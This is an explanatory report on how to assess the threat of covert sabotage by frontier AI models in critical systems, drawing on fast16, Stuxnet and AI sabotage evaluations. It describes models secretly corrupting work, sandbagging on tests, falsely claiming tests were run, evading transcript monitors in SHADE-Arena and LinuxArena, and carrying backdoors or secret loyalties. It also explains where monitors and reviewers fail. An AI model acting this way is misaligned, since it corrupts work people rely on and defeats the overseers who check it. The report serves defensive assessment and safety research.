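# Covert sabotage by frontier AI models: how to assess the threat to critical systems

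## What covert sabotage by AI is and who could be behind it

Covert sabotage is deliberate damage to work or systems, disguised as normal operation or honest error. It became a concern with AI once AI systems began to do work that people rely on without redoing it, such as changing software, running experiments and summarising results. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, in February 2026 the company was using its model Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for its own coding and data generation, in some settings with no human operator. The worry is greatest for critical systems, meaning those whose failure could cause serious harm. Examples include power grids, payment systems, weapons simulations and the development of AI itself.

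Research on covert sabotage by AI is still new. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) introduced tests for four abilities: steering people towards bad decisions, slipping bugs into code, hiding dangerous capabilities during testing, and undermining the systems that oversee other models. The models tested are now several generations old. Researchers have since defined sabotage in different ways, so an example helps to make the terms clear.

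A hypothetical engineering firm designs pressure vessels for chemical plants. It uses a simulation program to decide how thick the steel should be, and an AI maintains the program's code. The AI is built on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The firm runs the model as an agent, meaning it works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, files or email. Each running copy is an instance. The firm may have dozens of instances running at once from the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves), with one repairing code, another testing the repairs and another writing the weekly summary.

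The firm's computers keep a log of which account changed which file, and when. Each instance also leaves a transcript of its messages, its tool calls and its written reasoning, which is the text a model produces while working out what to do. To learn why a change was made, the firm has to read the transcript, where the explanation comes from the agent itself. That matters because the agent is an insider, meaning a person or agent with legitimate access who could misuse it. Every engineer who gives the agent instructions is also an insider.

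### One wrong number, four explanations

Suppose the program starts to overstate the strength of a certain steel at high temperature, so designs that should fail the safety check now pass. The log shows that the agent changed the strength value. At least four explanations are consistent with this evidence.

The agent may have misread a table, which would be an honest error. It may have had the right figure, entered a wrong one and described the change as routine maintenance, which would be covert sabotage. It may have objected to the project, entered a placeholder to delay it, and said so in a message that nobody opened. That would be a disclosed intervention, an unauthorised action that the agent tells its supervisors about. Or the change may date from a trial of whether the agent could handle material data before the firm gave it wider access, and the agent may have deliberately failed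 a task it was able to do. Researchers call this sandbagging.

If a model confesses to sabotage only when questioned, the confession is useful but comes too late to count as telling the team. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) counts an intervention as covert when the model secretly changes the work while presenting it as legitimate. In the paper's main example, Gemini 3.1 Pro spoiled a simulated training run it had objected to, and admitted it when the project lead asked directly. The paper still classifies the intervention as covert.

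Sandbagging is harder to separate from covert sabotage. Anthropic described sandbagging as a model hiding its full capabilities in one situation only to reveal them in another. An agent that sandbags a test distorts the firm's estimate of its abilities but does not harm the vessels. Yet Anthropic's later risk report also lists sandbagging on safety research, which is real work, among its risk pathways (a risk pathway is a specific chain of events leading from a model's action to serious harm). An agent that holds back on a real task and presents the result as its best effort has damaged the task, so it makes more sense to call that covert sabotage and keep the term "sandbagging" for tests.

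It is even harder to tell error from deceit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, gives examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. In one, the model said it had tested work end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic lists these as shortcomings, and neither implies that the model was trying to make the work fail. But a false claim of testing would look the same in the engineering firm's records whether it came from carelessness or from an attempt to get a bad figure through. Anthropic also found signs in the model's internal workings that Mythos 5 can represent a reckless action as a transgression while taking it to achieve a user's goal. A model can therefore represent an act as wrong without aiming to cause damage, and such an act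 would not be sabotage in the sense used here, which requires that aim.

In every case, the firm has to withdraw the figure and recheck every design that used it. If the cause was a misread table, the engineers also correct the entry, look for the same mistake elsewhere and add a check. If the agent intervened and disclosed it, they have to answer its objection and decide whether it should keep the power to stop a project, but they can still believe its reports. If the agent was sandbagging, its test results are less reliable than the firm thought, and any permission the firm granted because of them is less justified.

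Sabotage is far harder to put right than an honest mistake, because everything the agent touched comes under suspicion, including its own test reports, and so do other instances of the same model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a fictional case on a national scale, set in 2028. A developer discovers that its coding agent has been planting flaws for nine months, and companies and government end up rewriting years of infrastructure because they can no longer tell sound code from bad. A firm that mistakes sabotage for an error will correct one figure and leave the others in place. If it mistakes an error for sabotage, it will throw away good work and perhaps accuse an innocent employee.

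Nobody can judge intent from the number alone. Lynch and colleagues look at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed when they varied the scenario. They treat the written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what drove the action. Varying the scenario is probably the most useful method for the engineering firm, which can give fresh instances the same task, remove whatever the agent might have objected to, and see whether the figure still comes out wrong. The results can mislead, because an agent that suspects it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) may behave better than it did on Tuesday.

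Some definitions of sabotage don't require intent. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 defines it as a model's tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". This is reasonable for a developer estimating its total risk, because a corrupted safety result does the same harm whether or not the model intended it, but it is too broad for someone deciding how to respond to a particular agent. The report concludes that the model's overall risk was very low but not negligible. That conclusion has little bearing on a hostile employee or a foreign intelligence service, because the report excludes threats in which people's intentional acts play a central role.

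### Who could be behind it

If the wrong figure was sabotage, a person may have told the agent to put it there. That person could be an employee or an outsider with a stolen account, and either could be working for a state. They need access only to the agent's instructions or to material it reads, and the model can be the same one that every other customer uses. Lynch and colleagues call it harmful compliance when a model follows a harmful request. If the agent has no way of knowing what the change is for, only the person intends the harm. Banerjee and Aarne list geopolitical competition, intelligence collection and sabotage as motives for states, and ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as motives for insiders. An employee risks prosecution, while a state risks diplomatic damage and possible retaliation. Banerjee and Aarne drew up these profiles for attacks on the models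 themselves, but there is no obvious reason why the motives would change when the attacker only gives a model instructions.

Someone may also have altered the model before the firm ran it. The simpler alteration is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. For example, an agent with a backdoor might maintain code faultlessly for years and go wrong only on one customer's projects. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a second kind, a secret loyalty, in which the model covertly advances a specific party's interests while appearing to operate normally. A secret loyalty is more flexible than a backdoor because neither the occasion nor the action need be fixed in advance. The paper describes the first models built to have narrow secret loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet manage the full version, scheming for an attacker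 across many situations without a trigger, but might soon. Newer models may already be able to.

To alter a model, an attacker needs influence over its training data or access to the developer's systems, but no access to the engineering firm. The developer's own staff are therefore best placed to do it. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need. They add that junior engineers who work directly on training have the same opportunity and are less visible.

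A mild case of this is already publicly known. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics called it "secret sabotage", and within days Anthropic apologised and began visibly passing such requests to an older model. In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one could be narrower and ship sooner with few false alarms.

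The critics' label is partly right, because the answers were deliberately weakened and looked to users like the model's ordinary work. But Anthropic had published the policy, and its stated aim was to withhold help from competitors, which is less serious than corrupting what they built. The episode matters here mainly because a commercial developer, without state backing and for reasons it was willing to defend in public, made a model underperform for chosen users in a way those users could not see.

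The remaining possibility is that the model acted for reasons of its own. Banerjee and Aarne describe misaligned agents as systems that develop, in training, goals their developers did not intend. Such an agent does not need to break in, because it can use the access the firm has granted it. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misaligned goals, which a model would pursue and conceal across a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, where a dangerous goal appears only in a narrow set of interactions. Gemini's objection to one experiment looks more like the second kind. A model with a coherent hidden goal would also work against an investigation, while one that went wrong in a single context might truthfully answer questions about what it did.

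The evidence for each possibility is in a different place. If a person ordered the sabotage, the instruction is in the transcript or in the records of the account that sent it, and a fresh instance without that instruction should do honest work. If someone altered the model, the firm's own records may show nothing odd, and the evidence is in the developer's training data history and saved copies of the weights. If the model acted on its own, there is no instruction, though its written reasoning may show a motive.

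The firm will struggle to tell a model that someone has tampered with from one acting on goals of its own. In both cases the agent has done damage that nobody at the firm asked for, and new instances may do it again. Even developers cannot fully separate the two. Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because its predecessors showed no signs of them. But it concedes that someone could make the new model differ from its predecessors by tampering with its training, and that the company's precautions cannot definitively rule this out.

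### The claim in roon's post

In June 2026 an OpenAI employee known as roon published a post that named several of these threats together: corrupted results, deleted history and large-scale coordination. It referred to the "sophon", which in Liu Cixin's science fiction is a supercomputer inside a single proton that aliens send to Earth to hold back human science by interfering with experiments. The post assumed that only a state would attempt such a thing, and raised the problem of verifying agreements. It appeared on the day news broke of Anthropic's retreat over Fable 5, but it is unclear whether roon had that episode in mind.

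All this is a claim to be tested, and the first step is to separate the three abilities it involves. In the engineering firm, corrupting a result means changing the steel figure, deleting history means removing the change from the log, and coordination means that the instance reviewing the code knowingly lets the figure through. Evidence that models have one of these abilities is only weak evidence that they have the others. But the abilities do reinforce each other. With an intact log, the engineers can trace a bad figure back to Tuesday, and an independent reviewer might have stopped it that day. A saboteur with all three abilities would leave the firm with much less evidence to work from.

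Roon's assumption about states is the weakest part. States do have a record of aiming malware at engineering work, as with Stuxnet and fast16, and Banerjee and Aarne rate them the likeliest to tamper with frontier models. But they also rate insiders and terrorist organisations moderately likely to try, and they report that a lone security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. (The backdoor let users get round the model's safety limits, which is far less serious than sabotaging a power grid.) They leave out criminals who are after money, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. Tampering with a frontier model is also harder than the alternatives. Someone with access and a grudge could order an unaltered agent to spoil a simulation, and a model acting for its own reasons would need no sponsor. The assumption is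 more plausible for the whole operation, carried out across many organisations at once, than for any single part of it.

The point about agreements is more convincing. If two governments promised not to sabotage each other's AI projects or power grids, each would need some way to tell sabotage from an accidental bug. The engineering firm has the same problem, but here the other government would have a strong reason to call any error an accident, and the best evidence may be on computers that only that government can inspect.

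To test such a claim for a particular system, an assessor first traces how a corrupted result could lead to serious damage there. The assessor then judges whether a model could carry out the sabotage, and whether the model or someone directing it would attempt it. Next, the assessor checks results for subtle corruption and records for deletion or falsification, and compares coordinated instances of a model with human insiders. The last step is to combine the findings into an estimate of risk.

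## Tracing how a corrupted result could damage a critical system

A wrong number does no harm until a person or a machine acts on it. Two pieces of malware from the 2000s, fast16 and Stuxnet, are probably the best examples of how that happens. People wrote both long before frontier models existed, but both depended on engineers trusting false information from their own computers, as covert sabotage by an AI would.

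### fast16 and the second computer

In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne published the first account of fast16, malware whose core components date from 2005. According to SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), it introduced small, systematic errors into the results of a few programs that do high-precision calculations. The researchers compared it with software of the period and identified three likely targets: LS-DYNA (crash and explosion simulation), PKPM (structural engineering) and MOHID (water modelling).

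A month later, a second analysis, Symantec's *Fast16*, confirmed that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and showed that it also targeted AUTODYN, a similar program. Symantec found that the malware interfered only with full-scale simulations of high-explosive detonations, where it falsified the calculated pressure in a material so dense that it was almost certainly uranium inside a nuclear weapon. The results of a simulated car crash would presumably have been correct, so an engineer who tested the program on a familiar problem would have found nothing wrong.

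It is unclear how the engineers interpreted the results. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright argues that they would have thought their designs were failing and wasted time trying to fix them. Symantec leaves open whether the false results looked like failure, success or just an anomaly. Its analysts also noticed that fast16's developers had added support for an older version of the simulation software after supporting a newer one. Perhaps the engineers had seen something odd, blamed the newer version and gone back to the older one.

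The malware went unrecognised for about twenty years. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal in 2017. The site scans files with many antivirus programs, and in 2026 almost none of them flagged the copy. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it in 2019. Zero Day reported that he and a colleague tried for years to decipher it and succeeded only with the help of AI.

An engineer who doubts a result will often run the calculation again on another machine. But fast16 copied itself to other computers on the same network, so the second machine would have given the same wrong answer. This is a common-mode error, in which one fault affects several supposedly separate checks in the same way. Agreement between two computers is evidence that a result is correct only if a fault in one is unlikely to be in the other.

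AI can produce common-mode errors without copying anything. In the pressure-vessel firm, ten designers on ten computers all read the steel's strength from the table that the agent maintains. If a second instance of the same model reviews the change, it may miss the same error or have the same hidden goal. A human reviewer who reads only the agent's summary does not check the change independently. A hand calculation from the steelmaker's published data would be an independent check, and so would a program from another supplier with its own table.

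The code shows which programs fast16 altered and during what kind of simulation, and its timestamps date it to 2005, but its authorship has to be inferred. The name fast16 appears in a leaked list that warned operators at the US National Security Agency (NSA) about other software they might find on a target's computer, with the note "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA therefore knew of fast16 and may have regarded it as friendly, but the list doesn't prove that the NSA wrote it. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judged it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States.

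The victim's identity is also inferred. Albright told Zero Day that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium suggested Iran, though he could not exclude North Korea or Syria. Neither SentinelLABS nor Symantec names a computer that fast16 infected, so nobody outside the operation can say how much delay it caused. Zero Day disputes SentinelLABS's claim that fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, because Stuxnet's developers were registering internet domains for their operation by November 2005.

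### Stuxnet and the normal readings

Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) shows that it had two versions, which many accounts treat as one. The earlier version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while the control room saw a recording of normal readings. The later version changed the speed of the rotors. It didn't need a recording because rotor speed is normally constant, so a display that kept showing the last value from before the attack looked normal.

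Langner thinks the attackers deliberately avoided a catastrophe. The sudden loss of hundreds of centrifuges would have led Iran's engineers to the cause, and Iran had thousands of spares. He estimates that wearing the rotors out early delayed the programme by two years, about as much as sudden destruction would have, and it left the engineers doubting their own competence. An assessor who looks only for explosions and blackouts would miss this kind of damage.

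It is uncertain how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. The speeds written into Stuxnet closely match that type of centrifuge. But up to ten per cent of these centrifuges broke each year even without Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues also could not confirm that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet was designed to target, so they concluded only that Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation.

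One signal the attackers didn't control was the sound of the centrifuges. Langner points out that in the later version, whole groups of 164 centrifuges slowed almost to a stop and sped up again, and that staff in the hall could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection.

Stuxnet damaged machines that were already running, whereas fast16 corrupted the design work before anything had been built. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), written before Symantec had identified the nuclear simulations, suggested that the aim was to make a material look stronger than it was. That guess now looks wrong for fast16, but it describes the pressure-vessel firm's problem exactly. Overstating a material's strength is more dangerous than understating it, because engineers go on to build the design.

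### What the operations needed, and how much of it AI supplies

Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) estimated a core team of five to ten people working for six months, plus testers, managers and people to build a copy of the target. The whole operation took longer. According to Zero Day, the developers ran a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006, and a Dutch mole installed the malware in Iran in the autumn of 2007. Nobody has published a headcount for fast16, but Vikram Thakur of Symantec called the expertise and human effort behind it "massive". fast16 handled up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that someone kept telling its developers, over several years, which version the engineers were using.

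Both operations also needed detailed knowledge of the target. Reversemode considers such an attack almost impossible without knowing virtually every internal detail of the system. Langner argues that the Stuxnet attackers must have tested on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones behave differently.

AI most clearly reduces the need for programmers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. Its paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reports that the models' performance kept rising with more computing power and showed no sign of levelling off. Those models are already old, so the results probably understate what current ones can do.

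AI also helps people understand unfamiliar software, as the deciphering of fast16 showed. SentinelOne later turned that investigation into an eight-stage test for AI models. According to SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), two of the six model families completed it, and both made real errors. Such errors slow an investigator down, but a single one might be enough to expose a covert sabotage operation.

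The biggest change is in the saboteur's access and knowledge, which come more from the agent's job than from its skill. Stuxnet's developers needed a mole, and later contractors who carried the malware in without knowing it. An agent that maintains a simulation program already has access. It has read the code and the manuals, and it installed the version the engineers are using. A person who can give that agent instructions gets much of what fast16's developers must have spent years collecting.

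AI is less able to replace physical testing of an attack. A model can simulate a plant, but the simulation may omit details such as a worn bearing or a sticking valve, which can make a covert attack fail. Physical testing is less necessary when the target is itself software, like the engineering firm's program.

Stuxnet is a poor guide to the resources that sabotage generally requires. Langner accepted that it took the resources of a state, but he expected later attackers to choose easier and more numerous targets, such as civilian infrastructure, and to tolerate a higher rate of failure.

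### Mapping where people trust AI output

An assessor can start from a list of every place where AI writes code, analyses data, controls equipment or advises on decisions, or from the plant's existing hazard analysis, which sets out what could burst, burn or stop. Langner expected attackers to start from the hazard analysis and complained that defenders seldom did. It is better to use both the list and the analysis, because the list doesn't show which errors are dangerous and the analysis probably predates the AI.

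For each use, the assessor asks who relies on the output, what checks it, and how long an error could last before it showed. In the pressure-vessel firm the answers might look like this:

| What the AI does | Who relies on it | What checks it | How long an error could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code: maintains the program that holds the steel's strength | Everyone who designs a vessel in that steel | Code review; the steelmaker's published data | Years, perhaps until a vessel fails |
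| Analyses data: summarises laboratory tests of steel samples | The engineers who set the strength figures | The raw measurements, if the laboratory keeps them | Months, until the next batch of samples |
| Controls equipment: adjusts the furnace that hardens the steel | Furnace operators | A separate thermometer; hardness tests on the finished part | Hours or days |
| Advises on decisions: recommends which vessels in service to inspect first | The customer's maintenance managers | An inspector's judgement; inspections chosen at random | Years, until a vessel that nobody inspected leaks |

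How long an error can last matters at least as much as how close the AI is to the machinery. The AI acts directly on hot metal in the furnace, but a wrong temperature produces bad parts within a day, and the hardness test catches them. If the strength figure is wrong, the factory may spend years shipping vessels that depend on it.

"Code review" in the third column is too vague. The assessor needs to know what information the reviewer looks at and where it comes from, because a check that draws on the same table, model or summary as the result it checks may fail along with it. A simple test is to plant a harmless wrong value, with the managers' permission, and see who notices and when.

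The list also has to cover where an output goes after its first reader. Once the strength figure is in a design manual, nothing shows that an AI put it there, and an engineer at another company may copy it in good faith. Some equipment the firm buys contains AI, so the assessor also has to ask suppliers about that.

The uses that deserve attention first are those where an error could do serious harm, would last a long time and would not be checked separately. Three current cases show how much uses can differ on these points.

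### Converting old code

Much of the world's scientific and engineering simulation still runs on FORTRAN, and much of its banking and government administration on COBOL, both programming languages from the 1950s. In June 2026 the AI researcher Joshua Achiam warned about using AI to convert such code. The warning is apt because many organisations have hardly anyone left who could check the converted code.

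Converting COBOL systems used to be too expensive for most owners. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its coding tool could do much of the analysis, and IBM, which sells the mainframe computers COBOL runs on, lost nearly 13% of its share price in a day. An estimated 95% of cash-machine transactions in the United States rely on COBOL, according to Slashdot's *IBM Shares Crater 13% After Anthropic Says Claude Code Can Tackle COBOL* (2026). Computing's *AI can rewrite COBOL and IBM investors are panicking* reports that fewer people understand the language each year and that the documentation is out of date. This shortage of experts makes AI attractive for the work, but it also leaves fewer people who can review the converted code.

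Modernising FORTRAN code presents the same difficulty. A programmer in the forum thread *IBM stock falls after Anthropic says AI can now modernize old software* found Claude good at modernising old code but quickly ran into problems that would be very hard to resolve without deep experience of the language. Another contributor has an AI write a conversion script and corrects the script when the output looks wrong. A short script is easier to review than a whole converted program, but a fault in the script will recur wherever it applies.

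In ordinary maintenance, a reviewer looks at the few lines that changed, but a conversion changes every line, so a corrupted one doesn't stand out. The best check is to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. A bank that did this would see most errors within days, because its accounts have to balance and customers complain about missing money. But an error in a rule that applies only to a rare kind of pension might go unnoticed until someone claimed one.

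Comparing the old and new programs' results is harder for a simulation. The new program may round numbers differently, so its results will differ slightly from the old ones even when the conversion is perfect. The team has to decide how large a difference to accept. A deliberate error could fall within that margin, and the team would need statistical analysis to distinguish it from rounding.

The old program can serve as an independent check on the converted code only while it still runs. Owners usually convert code so they can switch off the old machine, and doing so removes the best evidence of what the program did. Keeping a working copy, along with test cases that people wrote before the AI was involved, costs little compared with the conversion. Test cases that the converting model wrote are much less useful.

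### AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA, published guidance on AI in the systems that run power stations, waterworks and factories. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, sorts a plant into levels, from sensors and valves at the bottom to the business network at the top. Small predictive models typically work at the lower levels, for example to spot a failing pump. Large language models, which frontier agents are built on, typically work at the top, on data copied out of the plant.

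For now, a frontier model in this setting mostly advises, so its errors mostly affect machinery through people who act on its advice. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

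The level at which an AI runs can still mislead an assessor about which systems it can affect. Industrial controllers have no screen or keyboard, as Langner explains, and engineers program them from ordinary laptops. If an agent on the business network drafts a controller's program and an engineer loads it, the agent's work runs on the controller even though the agent never left that network.

The guidance includes a fictional example of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that a mistaken prediction could lead the owner to replace equipment too early. For sabotage, the opposite error, reporting that a failing generator is healthy, is far worse. The maintenance team relies on the report and doesn't open the generator up, so the error lasts until the generator breaks, unless someone measures the machine in another way.

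CISA and its partners also advise training staff to check AI output against vibration, temperature and voltage readings and against their own senses, the check that might have worked at Natanz. They also recommend letting data flow out of the plant without giving the AI a lasting connection back in. They wrote mainly with unreliable or hacked AI in mind, but both measures would work just as well against an agent that intended harm.

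### AI that builds the next AI

By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to a company post that Nolan (2026) reported. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the September share above 90%. These figures don't measure how carefully anyone checked the code, which matters more here than how much of it Claude wrote.

Suppose an instance of a frontier model maintains the code that scores safety tests and introduces a fault that makes dangerous answers count as safe. The developer's safety staff rely on the score, as do the executives who approve the release and, eventually, everyone who uses the new model. The fault doesn't crash anything, so it lasts until an outside tester gets a different result or the new model does something alarming in use. By then, the new model may be helping to build its successor.

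Faults that make a model less capable are likely to be noticed much sooner, because developers watch performance closely, customers complain, and a wasted training run costs a lot of money. Customers don't complain when a model is slightly less safe than its score suggests, so an assessor should look harder at the code behind safety results than at the code behind performance results. Developers' published lists of risk pathways are a useful guide to which other pathways to trace.

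The risk of common-mode error is unusually high in this work because one model may write the test, run it and summarise the outcome, while another instance of the same model reviews the code. For a separate check, a second team could write its own scoring code without that model's help and apply it to the saved weights. If developers keep the weights and test data, they can repeat a test years later, unlike engineers who have tested a pressure vessel until it burst.

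### What limits the damage

Most errors never cause damage because some barrier stops them first. An assessment that leaves out these barriers will exaggerate the threat, but each barrier stops only certain kinds of error.

Automatic safety shutdowns work best when they don't depend on the software they protect against. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at a fixed pressure whatever a computer reports. At Natanz, safety systems could empty the centrifuges of gas. Albright and colleagues thought these systems might have saved some of the machines, since Symantec had found nothing in the code it studied that would block them. But the earlier version of Stuxnet attacked the plant's protection system. Such systems often run on the same kind of controller as the rest of a plant, and Langner notes that their extra reliability features were never designed to withstand an attack.

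A relief valve protects a vessel against too much pressure, but even a perfect valve does not correct a design error. If the steel is weaker than the designers believed, the vessel may burst before the valve opens.

A physical test may miss the error if it relies on the same corrupted table. Manufacturers fill a new pressure vessel with water and pump it above its working pressure, and a badly overrated vessel may well fail then, where it can hurt nobody. But the test uses cold water, while the firm's false figure is for the steel's strength when hot. Design codes commonly raise the test pressure to compensate, using the ratio of the steel's permitted stress when cold to its permitted stress when hot. If the firm takes the hot value from the corrupted table, the ratio will be too low, and so will the test pressure. The test is a separate check only if the hot value comes from another source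 or from heating a sample of the steel and pulling it apart.

Researchers who run no physical tests rely entirely on simulations. Albright believes that Iran was continuing its weapons research on computers alone when fast16 was active, which would have made the simulations an attractive target. Working only on computers would also have limited the damage. He doubts that the false results ever reached a real device, so the harm was probably lost time.

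Manual operation is the last resort. CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on it or on conventional automation. Manual operation depends on operators noticing that something is wrong, which is hard when the screens look normal, and still knowing how to run the plant. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes those skills. An owner who counts on manual operation should have staff occasionally run the plant by hand, with the AI switched off, and time how long they can keep it going.

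## Assessing whether a model is capable of covert sabotage

To put a wrong strength figure into the pressure-vessel program and leave it there for years, an agent must be able to edit a table, understand what the table is for, choose a value that engineers will believe, and avoid revealing what it did afterwards. If a model lacks any one of these abilities, it will probably fail unless a person helps it, whatever its goals are.

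Evan Hubinger (2024), in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, listed four capabilities a model would need for catastrophic sabotage. Situational awareness means understanding where the model is running and what its work is for. Planning means having a workable plan, and consistency means following it in every context, including across separate instances of the model. Subterfuge means acting without arousing suspicion, which involves passing up many opportunities for sabotage. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, was writing about future models roughly as capable as people. He thought such a model might also need to persuade someone, but that the persuasion could be quite simple.

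Most tests measure something narrower than these four, so it helps to divide them further.

### The first tests

In October 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its four sabotage evaluations. When a model pushed people hard towards a bad business decision, they chose wrongly more often but also became more suspicious. In a coding game, the attacking model had to keep several serious bugs in place for a simulated two weeks. It won about 10% of the time when Claude 3 Opus reviewed the code, and about 1% of the time when the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed it.

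Anthropic trained a model to hide a dangerous ability, which cut its test performance to 36.1% of normal, and safety training then restored it to 95.6%. In the last evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told to grade harmful conversations as harmless. It lowered the scores, but a second model monitoring the process detected this. Anthropic concluded that minimal precautions were enough for these models and that later models would need more realistic tests.

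Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available to a small group of customers. Anthropic judged that the model might be able to complete every task in the report's risk pathways if it had enough computing power, was not monitored and could try again after failing. Anthropic remained unsure whether the model could complete the tasks secretly and on the first attempt.

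### Knowing the target

An agent that doesn't know where designers get the steel's strength has no reason to alter that figure rather than any other. To avoid detection, it also needs to know which checks the figure will go through. The firm can test this knowledge safely by giving a new instance the agent's usual access, asking it to write down who uses each file, what checks it, and what would happen if it were wrong, and having engineers mark the answers. The new instance may do poorly only because it has had an hour to look around, while the working agent has had months. Good answers don't indicate bad intent, and the firm can use them to improve its own list of where it relies on AI.

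The agent also has to tell real work from a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to score how far the model treated each audit scenario as a test and let that influence a choice. The score was at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

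cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The figure has another limitation for judging capability. Every audit scenario is a test, so the score can't show how often the model would mistake real work for one. A model that suspected a test everywhere would score highly and still be unable to tell when it was safe to act.

### Predicting what users expect

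A saboteur needs a value that is wrong enough to matter but close enough to what engineers expect that nobody checks it. If the program suddenly doubled the steel's strength, someone would look the figure up. A test could describe an experiment, ask the model what result specialists would expect and how large a difference they would accept, and compare its answers with the specialists' own. None of the tests of covert ability in Anthropic's April update or its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 measures this directly.

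The indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic describes an early version of Mythos 5.1 that rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version of the opponent won "decisively" in its runs, although the model could not run code. A tool that translates a model's internal states into words described the passage as a plausible fabrication. But a user who asks for a better opponent already expects the new one to win, so a plausible result was easy to fabricate.

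Specialists are harder to fool. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered and how new an idea was. A saboteur with the same weakness might choose an error that an experienced engineer would spot at once. It might choose a less obvious error when working with steel, though, because published tables give the expected values.

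### Making a change that looks ordinary

Researchers have measured this ability more than any other on the list. In SHADE-Arena, an agent gets a long ordinary task and a harmful side task, with instructions to finish both without alarming a monitor, a second model that reads the transcript. LinuxArena works in the same way on real Linux machines, where the side task might be to weaken a firewall. In September 2026 Anthropic reported these results for Mythos 5.1:

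| Test | Condition | Side task completed unnoticed | Compared with the best other Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Monitor can read the agent's reasoning | 16–17% | Equal to Mythos Preview |
| SHADE-Arena | Reasoning hidden from the monitor | About 25% | Slightly below Mythos Preview |
| LinuxArena | Agent reasons at length; monitor can read it | About 13% | Higher |
| LinuxArena | Agent's lengthy reasoning switched off | About 22% | Higher |

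Most attempts failed in every condition, but the scores depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored about 3.8% on SHADE-Arena when it reasoned at length, up from roughly zero for earlier models. In September, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 both scored 16% to 17%. Anthropic had since changed the monitor and begun testing every model with a set of optimised prompts and reporting the best result. Comparing Mythos Preview's April score with Mythos 5.1's September score would therefore suggest a fourfold improvement between models when there may have been none.

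A low score from a single prompt is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the model can do. In April, Anthropic tried to guard against this by searching for better prompts and testing a version of the model trained to refuse less, but neither raised the score much. It did not train the model on the task itself, which might have brought out more ability.

The score also depends on how good the reviewer is. In the 2024 coding game, the attacker's success fell tenfold against a better reviewer. At the engineering firm, the only reviewer may be a tired colleague who approves a change to one line. The firm's agent also changes strength figures as part of its normal work, so a harmful change there stands out less than a weakened firewall does in a job unrelated to firewalls. For both reasons, the published rates may be too low for a case like the firm's.

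### Holding to a plan

An agent that quickly enters a false figure in a table may have to keep it there for years. The agent has to leave the figure alone whenever it tidies the table and give the same explanation each time someone asks. Other instances of the model must do the same, since the one that maintains the table next month will not be the one that changed it. Hubinger therefore treats consistency as separate from planning, because a model can devise a good plan that its other instances fail to follow.

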